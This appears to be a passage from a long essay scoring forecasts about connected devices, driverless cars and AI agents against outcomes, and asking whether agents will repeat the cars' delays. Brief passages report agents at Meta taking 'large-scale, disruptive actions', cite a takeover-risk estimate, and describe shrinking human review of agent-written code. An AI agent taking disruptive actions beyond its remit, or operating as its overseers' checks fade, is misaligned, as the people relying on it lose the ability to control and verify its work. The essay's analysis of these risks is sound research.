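Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecast events were as likely to come early as late, whereas nearly every error for cars and devices was optimistic. The difference may arise because an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's main sample of 423 forecasts, 236 had a date for the event. Most of the other 187 had presumably not come true, though the analysts did not look for dates for some that predicted no change. If all 187 count as late, roughly seven in ten forecast events were late or had not happened. Leaving out open forecasts makes the forecasts look less optimistic than they were, as it does with a median stretch factor.

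#### Why computing did better

Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The forecasts the judges rated highest included business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and those they rated lowest included human hibernation. Similarly, Kott and Perconti found that military forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data.

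The two men were probably much too confident. Muehlhauser argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true, about twice the share that did.

The high accuracy of computing forecasts is consistent with Kay's view that people underestimated electronics. Forecasters could correctly predict that an innovation would arrive but not how far it would spread, and they could miss other innovations altogether. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study does not count technologies that nobody forecast, and the other scores also leave them out.

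#### What these studies can prove

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that events could fall anywhere within a 59-year period. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he does not find the comparison with random guessing convincing. He also concludes that we can learn little from such studies about what makes forecasts accurate, because the forecasts were often vague, rarely included probabilities, and were not part of an experiment.

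It is hard to separate the effect of using trends or expert panels from other causes. All 61 forecasts from expert panels came from a single 1964 report. Among forecasts based on trends, 68% of those in one NASA report succeeded, but only 20% of those in a United Nations report on agriculture did. So the subject or the forecasters may matter as much as the method. The effect of lead time is also uncertain, because Mullins found almost the same success rate at ten years, at 11 to 20 years, and beyond 20.

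### Were connected and autonomous devices forecast unusually badly?

How accurate the car forecasts were depends on the test. Six of the 18 predictions on Brooks's slide that have come due were right on a loose reading. That is 33%, close to Mullins's 37% for technology in general. On Brooks's own reading none were right, which would be unusually bad. Kott and Perconti's test is much easier, because a forecast passes if one system is in trial use anywhere in the developed world. By that test, most promises of driverless cars by 2020 would have come true, since Waymo was carrying some passengers in Arizona in 2019 with nobody at the wheel.

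Forecasters were therefore about as good at predicting that driverless cars would exist as people usually are at predicting new technology. They were worse at predicting how many there would be and who could use them. It is hard to say whether that failure was unusual, because most of the general studies do not score forecasts of large-scale use.

The closest comparison comes from TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that its ten-year forecasts were typically no more than about three years off, a stretch factor of at most 1.3. The stretch factor for the forecasts of 50 billion connected devices has already passed 1.5. TechCast's results may overstate its accuracy, because they rely on experts' opinions about whether a technology had reached 30%. Forecasts of connected devices were probably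 somewhat less accurate than usual, and their errors were unusually one-sided, with all six forecasters of the 2020 total too high. If each had been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all six being too high would be 1 in 64, though shared definitions and copied numbers make the result less surprising than that.

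## Scoring forecasts about AI agents that have already come due

Dated forecasts about AI agents go back only to about the start of 2025, and most looked less than two years ahead. This short record is still more directly relevant to the deployment of agents than anything about cars or thermostats. Every forecast of the number of connected devices in 2020 was too high, but forecasts about agents have erred in both directions. Company leaders mostly named dates that were too early, while outside forecasters mostly expected too little.

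### Agents joining the workforce

In a blog post that NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) dates to 6 January 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. Newport argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this did not happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard of famous predictions, also marks the forecast as missed.

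Whether the forecast came true depends on the resolution rule, because "may" and "first" leave very little that could prove it wrong. If it required only that some companies put agents to work, it came true on time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by 2 September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. On this reading, the stretch factor is at most 0.7.

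The second half of Altman's sentence, about what companies produce, took longer. The best evidence for any single company is about Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would be a material change in a company's output, and it gives a stretch factor of at most 1.9. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

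The forecast is still open if it is read as a claim about companies in general. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of forecasts from the previous 18 months, finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. The stretch factor for this reading is at least 1.9 and rising.

Soon after Altman, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made the plainer claim that 2025 would be the year when ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and the announcement showed it booking a trip. Weil's claim came true as a product forecast, with a stretch factor of about 0.5, but it did badly as a forecast of adoption. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that such assistants struggled to find many users that year.

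In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised an Ars Technica report on an abandoned plan at Meta, the owner of Facebook, to reorganise around AI. Meta had intended to cut some teams by 60%. The report also describes agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

Nobody outside Salesforce can score its aim of deploying a billion agents by the end of 2025. A billion would have been about one agent for every eight people on Earth, and how plausible that is depends on what counts as an agent. If a retailer sets up one agent and it answers a million customers, a seller could report one agent or a million. "Deployed" is also unclear, since it might mean switched on once or used every day.

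### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how the parts fit together and whether the design was secure.

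People often repeat the forecast without that last part, and they assume a meaning for "the code", which Amodei did not define. He could have meant code at Anthropic, code at firms that use AI heavily, or all the code that anyone writes. Nobody counts the world's code, so nobody can look up the outcome on the broadest reading. If the forecast on that reading had not come true by 5 December 2026, its stretch factor is at least 3.4, using the later end of Amodei's range. If the forecast of "essentially all" had not come true by then either, its factor is at least 1.7.

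The narrowest reading of the forecast may well have come true by now, though perhaps late. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, it is hard to imagine that people still type most of the company's code. But only Anthropic can measure how much of its code AI writes, and its chief executive made the forecast.

Even if everyone agreed on how to count lines, the share written by AI would be a poor measure of how much of programmers' work it has taken over. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then gets an agent that adds 900 lines a day of tests, scripts and experiments that nobody would have written before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still writes as much as before. If the agent had instead taken over 90 of the original 100 lines, AI's share would also be 90%, but the programmer would write only 10 lines a day and have a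 very different job.

Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he would not have predicted the specific direction code took. If his six-month forecast about code came true a year or two late, its stretch factor would be 3 to 5.

### The milestones of *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast of this period is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how AI agents might come to automate AI research, and gives numbers for many of the steps. Two of its five authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026.

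For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 in July 2026 after a preliminary look at newer data. A stretch factor is roughly the inverse of a pace, so these are factors of about 1.5 and 1.3. The result depends almost as much on the averaging method as on the data. They averaged by category, but counting every prediction equally gives a median pace of 0.84, or a stretch factor of 1.2.

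| Milestone in the scenario | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%; still only 81% at the end of 2025 | Stretch at least 3 |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Stretch about 2 |
| Leading company's revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion | Ratio 0.9 |
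| Leading company's revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic, about $65 billion | Ratio 0.6 |
| Personal-assistant agents appear in mid-2025 but few people use them | Both happened | On time |
| Coding agents start to work more like employees | Mostly happened, though few people gave them instructions through office chat, as the scenario had imagined | On time |

The 2026 revenue figure comes from Todd, and the rest come from Lifland and Kokotajlo. The two large stretch factors are partly due to lead times of only about three months.

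Another milestone, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, has two scores because a mistake made the original graph steeper than the model behind it. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. A collector should score the curve that readers saw, which gives a stretch factor of about 1.5, and note the other score. Otherwise forecasters could correct their numbers after the outcome is known.

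Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that 2027 was the most likely year for their story's main events, but that their medians were somewhat later. That means they thought the events would more likely than not happen after 2027, so a stretch factor slightly above 1 is the expected result.

AI's speedup of AI research has since gone from one of the slowest measures relative to the scenario to one of the fastest. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this speedup was smaller than the scenario had said, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for the start of 2025. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. The scenario did not reach that level until about five months later, so the stretch factor is roughly 0.8. Less than three months before the update, their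 most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the lead over the scenario probably disappears.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most forecasters now measure what agents can do by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

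METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than 100 tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

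GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. Anyone deploying GPT-5 had difficulty knowing beforehand which group a new job belonged to.

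Higher success rates shorten the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. The curve that METR uses, with task length on a logarithmic scale, then has a simple form, where *t* is the length in hours:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ 12)

This gives a success rate of 50% on 12-hour tasks, 80% on three-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates to each other.

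### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. There are 20 months between that paper and November 2026, so the old trend allows 20 ÷ 7, or about 2.9 doublings:

1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ 7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 33 months after the first paper. Horizons reached it in 20 months, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been too cautious, with a stretch factor of 0.6. Over those 20 months, horizons grew from one hour to 27, doubling about every 4.2 months on average. Kinniment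 and colleagues estimate that they now double every 3.6 months.

The two ends of that comparison come from different sets of tasks. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, calling this a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" (METR, 2026), and changed them again for the November report. By May the January tasks had become too easy for the models, so METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The November set has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

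A February 2026 estimate shows how poorly results from the different task sets match. On the January tasks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons had then doubled every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 68 hours by November. The figure reported for November was 27 hours, which on its own would suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months, slower than the old trend. The most likely explanation is that the February estimate was imprecise and that the new tasks are harder than January tasks of the same length. METR's 95% confidence interval for the February estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

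Despite all this, the conclusion that progress beat the old trend probably still holds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the results depended on the human timings. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference in speed between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 gives about 12, still well above 7, and the stretch factor would be 0.8.

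The doubling time changed less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the reported one.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast with a range, which makes it easier to score than most. On 14 January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra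 concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

Cotra's original forecast now looks good. With a month left, the reported figure is 27 hours, close to the median and well inside the range. Cotra had revised the forecast after one noisy measurement on a set of tasks that the models could already do nearly all of. But the new tasks may be harder than those Cotra had in mind, and today's models might score far above 40 hours on the old ones.

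Todd took part in LEAP, a panel that asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) about AI. Most of the panel expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd joined in August 2025, so the stretch factor is at most 0.5. Todd's own forecast of six hours looks close, but his forecasts were much too low on two tests that need less independent action. One was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. The best score was already 94% in September 2026.

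The largest error came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the wait was 21 months instead of about 30 years, a stretch factor of 0.06.

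Todd blames two habits for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Forecasters of connected devices made the opposite mistake when they took one or two strong years for a lasting trend. Todd also misread percentages. When a score has been doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

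Forecasters overestimated progress on at least one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents to a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, which the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, expected a top score of 88% by the end of that year, but the best model reached 81%.

### Horizons on real work

Few jobs are like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success. METR notes that its human testers knew no more about the project than a new employee would, and that agents do worse when a person judges the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

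Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between forecast time horizons and those on real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's AI use. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. For the same models, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times longer than those on real work. Naam finds that the gap has grown since June.

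These ratios are probably too large to take literally. Naam compares real work with figures converted from a general index of benchmark scores, not with METR's own measurements, and lists the choice of index among the objections to the method. Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the jobs that staff hand over, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A few more such jobs would push any agent's 80% horizon down to minutes.

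But other evidence points the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and according to Faisal none was good enough. The best, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago every attempt fell clearly below it.

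Forecasts about agents can therefore come true on a benchmark long before they come true in an office. A forecaster who expected a 27-hour horizon by late 2026 was right, but would have been wrong to expect firms to hand agents three-day projects and use the results without checking them.

### How widely people use agents

There is much less evidence on adoption than on capability, and most of it covers AI in general rather than agents. On the LEAP panel, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, about 30% below the actual figure of 5.7%. Agents can account for only part of that 5.7%, which also includes uses such as asking a chatbot to tidy up an email.

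That figure is far smaller than the 62% of respondents in McKinsey's mid-2025 survey who said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but both can be right. If 62 out of 100 firms with 1,000 staff each had a single team of 20 that gave half its tasks to an agent, a survey of firms would report 62% adoption, but agents would be doing 0.6% of the work. A forecast of the share of firms using agents can therefore come true while hardly anyone's job changes, and a vendor choosing which number to predict will usually prefer the share of firms.

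Neither number shows how closely people watch the agents.

Use also varies widely by occupation. Coding agents spread quickly in 2025, while general assistants for ordering food or filling in spreadsheets did not, much as *AI 2027* had predicted. METR has found that time horizons, the length of tasks agents can complete, grow at similar rates outside software but are at very different levels. It expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. An average across occupations can therefore hide that agents are routine in one profession and rare in many others.

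Revenue is the best-documented sign of adoption, although it includes chatbots as well as agents. Forecasters mostly underestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the typical forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

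### The scores side by side

The table gives each forecast on the reading that decides its score, as of 5 December 2026.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Stretch factor | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Surveyed AI researchers | AI solves a great open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | 0.06, if the solution of September 2026 holds | Far too slow |
| January 2025 | Altman | First agents at work in companies in 2025 | At most 0.7 | Right |
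| January 2025 | Altman | Agents change what companies produce in 2025 | At most 1.9 for one company; at least 1.9 for companies in general | Too fast |
| January 2025 | Weil | ChatGPT does real-world errands in 2025 | About 0.5 as a product | Right, but few people used it |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of the code by September 2025 | At least 3.4 if "the code" means everyone's and the share is still lower | Too fast, or untestable |
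| March 2025 | METR's trend, extended | 27-hour horizon in December 2027 | 0.6 | Too slow |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Numerical milestones, taken together | 1.3 to 1.5 | Somewhat too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI speeds up AI progress 1.7 times by about April 2027 | About 0.8 | Slightly too slow |
| August 2025 or later | LEAP panel | 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | At most 0.5 | Too slow |
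| By 2025 | Salesforce (target) | One billion agents by the end of 2025 | None | Untestable |

The two published scorecards reach opposite conclusions. By August 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 12 predictions and marked four as missed, including those by Altman and Amodei and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. The scorecards differ because they sample different people. The Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and people attract attention by naming early dates. Most of Todd's forecasts come from panels, where the organisers chose the questions and bold answers attract no attention.

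They agree about company leaders. Todd finds that only this group was too optimistic, and not by much. What a leader expected in six months typically took six to 18 months, a stretch factor of 1 to 3. Altman's and Amodei's scores mostly fall in that range, as do those for five car companies' promises with lead times of three to seven years (at least 1.7 to 3.1). But those car promises are all still unmet, so their factors can only grow, and the resemblance is weaker than it looks.

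## Deciding which lessons carry over to AI agents

People who know both self-driving cars and AI agents disagree about whether agents will go on to repeat the cars' long delay.

### Why agents might be as late as cars

In January 2025, Lee wrote that the mood in the AI industry "feels a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". Waymo ordered up to 62,000 minivans that year.

Enough time has passed to check the comparison. December 2026 is as long after Lee's essay as April 2020 was after the minivan deal, and in April 2020 Waymo had not yet opened its taxis to the public. Agents are further along, because anyone can subscribe to one, and companies were earning large sums from coding agents within months of the essay. But Lee was asking whether AI timelines were too aggressive, and strong early sales do not settle that, since smart speakers also sold well at first.

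Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy had a faultless ride through Palo Alto in a car from the project that became Waymo, and thought the technology was very close. He went on to lead the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview, he blamed the delay on how slowly reliability improves from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and beyond, and said Tesla gained only two or three of these nines in his five years there.

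Karpathy expects a wide gap between demonstration and product wherever failure has serious consequences. He thinks this doesn't apply to many jobs, but does apply to serious software, because one mistake can create a security hole that leaks the personal details of millions of people. He thinks the possible harm from bad software is almost unlimited. He doesn't expect the same gap in casual programming, where little depends on the result.

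Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions take that long to reorganise around a new tool. Even if agents became perfectly reliable tomorrow, which would remove Karpathy's reason for delay, an insurer would still have to change its procedures, contracts and training before using them.

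### Why driving might be a poor guide

Paul Christiano lost his bet on driverless taxis in July 2023 but warned against reading too much into the result. He wrote that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and drivers mainly need to avoid a bad mistake in the rare difficult ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests, reread their work and take their time. Christiano therefore saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back AI in software engineering as much as it had held back self-driving cars.

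He also disputed that experts had been wildly optimistic about cars. Almost everyone he had asked thought a 50% chance of ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He blamed the impression of optimism on company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. Both accounts can be right, because the early dates that Rodney Brooks collected came mostly from executives speaking in public, and an industry's public dates can be much too early while its engineers privately expect a long wait.

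By contrast, the researchers whose judgement Christiano most respected thought his forecast for very powerful AI was too cautious. This is only mildly reassuring, because he chose whose opinions to count.

Christiano and Karpathy agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Christiano listed the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" among the most important lessons of self-driving, admitted he had underestimated it, and expected to see it throughout machine learning. They differ on how many jobs require "actually good enough" performance before anyone can use the result.

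### What Christiano and others forecast now

In 2023 Christiano gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 3.5% a year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence is at least as hard to achieve, so his estimate for the coming year has risen roughly tenfold. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in Toronto the same month he described the risk of AI systems taking over within three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

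Christiano's estimates for driverless taxis had moved the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. His expected date has moved closer over the years, whereas Musk's dates for self-driving cars kept moving later. That is some reason to doubt that AI is following the same path as self-driving cars, though a forecaster's change of mind is much weaker evidence than an event. Christiano has also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which ties him to a seller of AI, although he spoke as a private citizen and wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep them secure.

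Other forecasters still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%, and his median year for full automation is 2040. Even Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

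These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Someone asking when insurers will let agents settle claims alone also needs to know what might prevent it, and the reasons self-driving cars were delayed are more useful for that.

### Comparing the causes of delay

Driving errors can kill people, while an agent's error in a draft usually takes only a few minutes to correct. Agents that pay suppliers, adjust a patient's medicine or change a live database are more like self-driving cars, because their mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked their work.

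Delivery robots suggest that the harm an error can do affects how soon a technology enters service, even when the task is similar. Starship's small robots, which drive themselves along pavements to deliver groceries, had made two million deliveries by October 2021, when Waymo's only driverless service open to the public was in the Phoenix area. A robot that makes a mistake at walking pace is unlikely to hurt anyone. This low risk got the robots into service early, but growth was not explosive, and the next two million deliveries took another 18 months.

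A driverless taxi service also needs cars, depots and cleaners in every city, and its software has to run on a computer that fits in the car. An agent needs none of this, and a customer with a harder task can rent more computing power, though this adds to the cost. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

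Copying an agent to new customers also takes longer than it seems when each customer's systems are different. At the same company, developers who took up AI submitted 44% more code changes in projects that began in 2022 or later. In older projects they submitted only 12% more, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He et al. could not tell whether the age of the code or its older technology made the difference. Old code may hold back agents at banks and governments, which have a lot of it, much as snow has held back Waymo.

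Agent tasks differ more sharply in whether they need approval before use. A company needs a permit to run driverless taxis in California, and medical regulators have to clear many kinds of diagnostic software, but an agent can draft a report without a regulator's permission. Permits were not the main obstacle for self-driving cars around 2018, however, so not needing them is a smaller advantage for agents than it might seem.

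The most important difference is probably that people can supervise agents cheaply. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, an agent succeeds at it with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the agent saves time when

c + (1 − p) × t < t, which simplifies to c < p × t

An agent that fails half the time can still save an office time. On a two-hour task, it does so if checking its work takes less than an hour. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average time per task, including redoing the failures, falls from two hours to an hour and a quarter. But watching a self-driving car takes as long as driving it, however good the car is, so a taxi company gains nothing until one person can look after many cars.

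The rule assumes that the checker catches every failure, so it is too favourable for work such as long contracts, where mistakes are hard to see. Naam argues that AI benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. Those tasks also take the least effort to check, so benchmark results are probably least informative about the jobs that most resemble driving.

Liability is also likely to delay agents that act alone more than agents that prepare work for someone to sign. A company that takes the driver out of a car takes on most of the driver's responsibility for crashes, but a lawyer or accountant who signs off an agent's work keeps the responsibility they always had. Liability may also keep people signing off agents' work long after they have stopped reading it closely.

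| Agent's task | Can someone undo a mistake? | Checking the work | How much it resembles driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Yes, until someone sends it | Quick | Hardly at all |
| Writing code that has to pass tests | Usually, by reversing the change | Partly automatic | A little |
| Answering customers | Partly, with an apology or refund | Practical only for a sample | Somewhat |
| Paying suppliers | Sometimes, if someone notices in time | Quick for a few large payments, slow for many small ones | Mostly |
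| Changing live systems | Not if data is gone and there is no copy | Possible only if the change can wait | Mostly |
| Choosing medical treatment | Often not | A clinician has to repeat much of the reasoning | Closely |

The same job can belong in different rows. A coding agent whose changes go live automatically is changing a live system, even if its owner thinks of it as a programming tool.

### What happened when programmers got agents

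Programmers adopted agents early, and their tools record most of what they do, so programming offers the best test of the two views.

The first evidence favoured the sceptics. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 and gave an unreliable result, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Their refusal probably led the study to underestimate the benefit of AI. But it does not prove that the tools make people faster, because developers also liked earlier AI tools that brought little measurable gain.

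In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched developers with similar ones from a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 180% more commits (recorded changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

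Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage in which both have equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

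where *A* is the work arriving from the stage before and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *A* doubles while *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows without limit, output never rises by more than 26%. Producing more code therefore soon stops helping unless people can review and release more of it.

In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common overall, but people did not use new apps more in total during the first three months after launch. Either the extra apps were not very good or they had not yet found their users, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

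Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. The study by He and colleagues covers one such company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer within twelve months. The company reached the goal in ten months, a stretch factor of about 0.8. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Amodei had forecast 13 months earlier that AI would reach that share within six months.

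AI caused only part of the doubling. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, the gain from AI was about 46%. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit developers' spending on AI.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The total number of changes had tripled, so the number of reversals must have roughly tripled too, but a code change is easy to reverse. This supports Christiano's view that programmers can use testing to find and correct errors that would be unacceptable in a car.

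Other figures from the company support Karpathy's view. The share of pull requests that a human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. Software reviewed most of the changes, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. A flat share of reversed changes is only a coarse sign of quality, because a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

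Reviewers elsewhere seem to have been stricter. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents made reviews longer, with more comments and more changes sent back for revision. Agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached finished software. Together, the two studies suggest that firms will struggle to keep both careful human review and most of the extra speed.

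Open-source projects show a similar decline in review, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

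AI agents avoided the delay that self-driving cars faced in tasks where people could check or reverse the agents' work, but the checking then became the constraint. A forecast that agents will write most of a firm's code needs a much smaller discount than a forecast that nobody will need to review that code.

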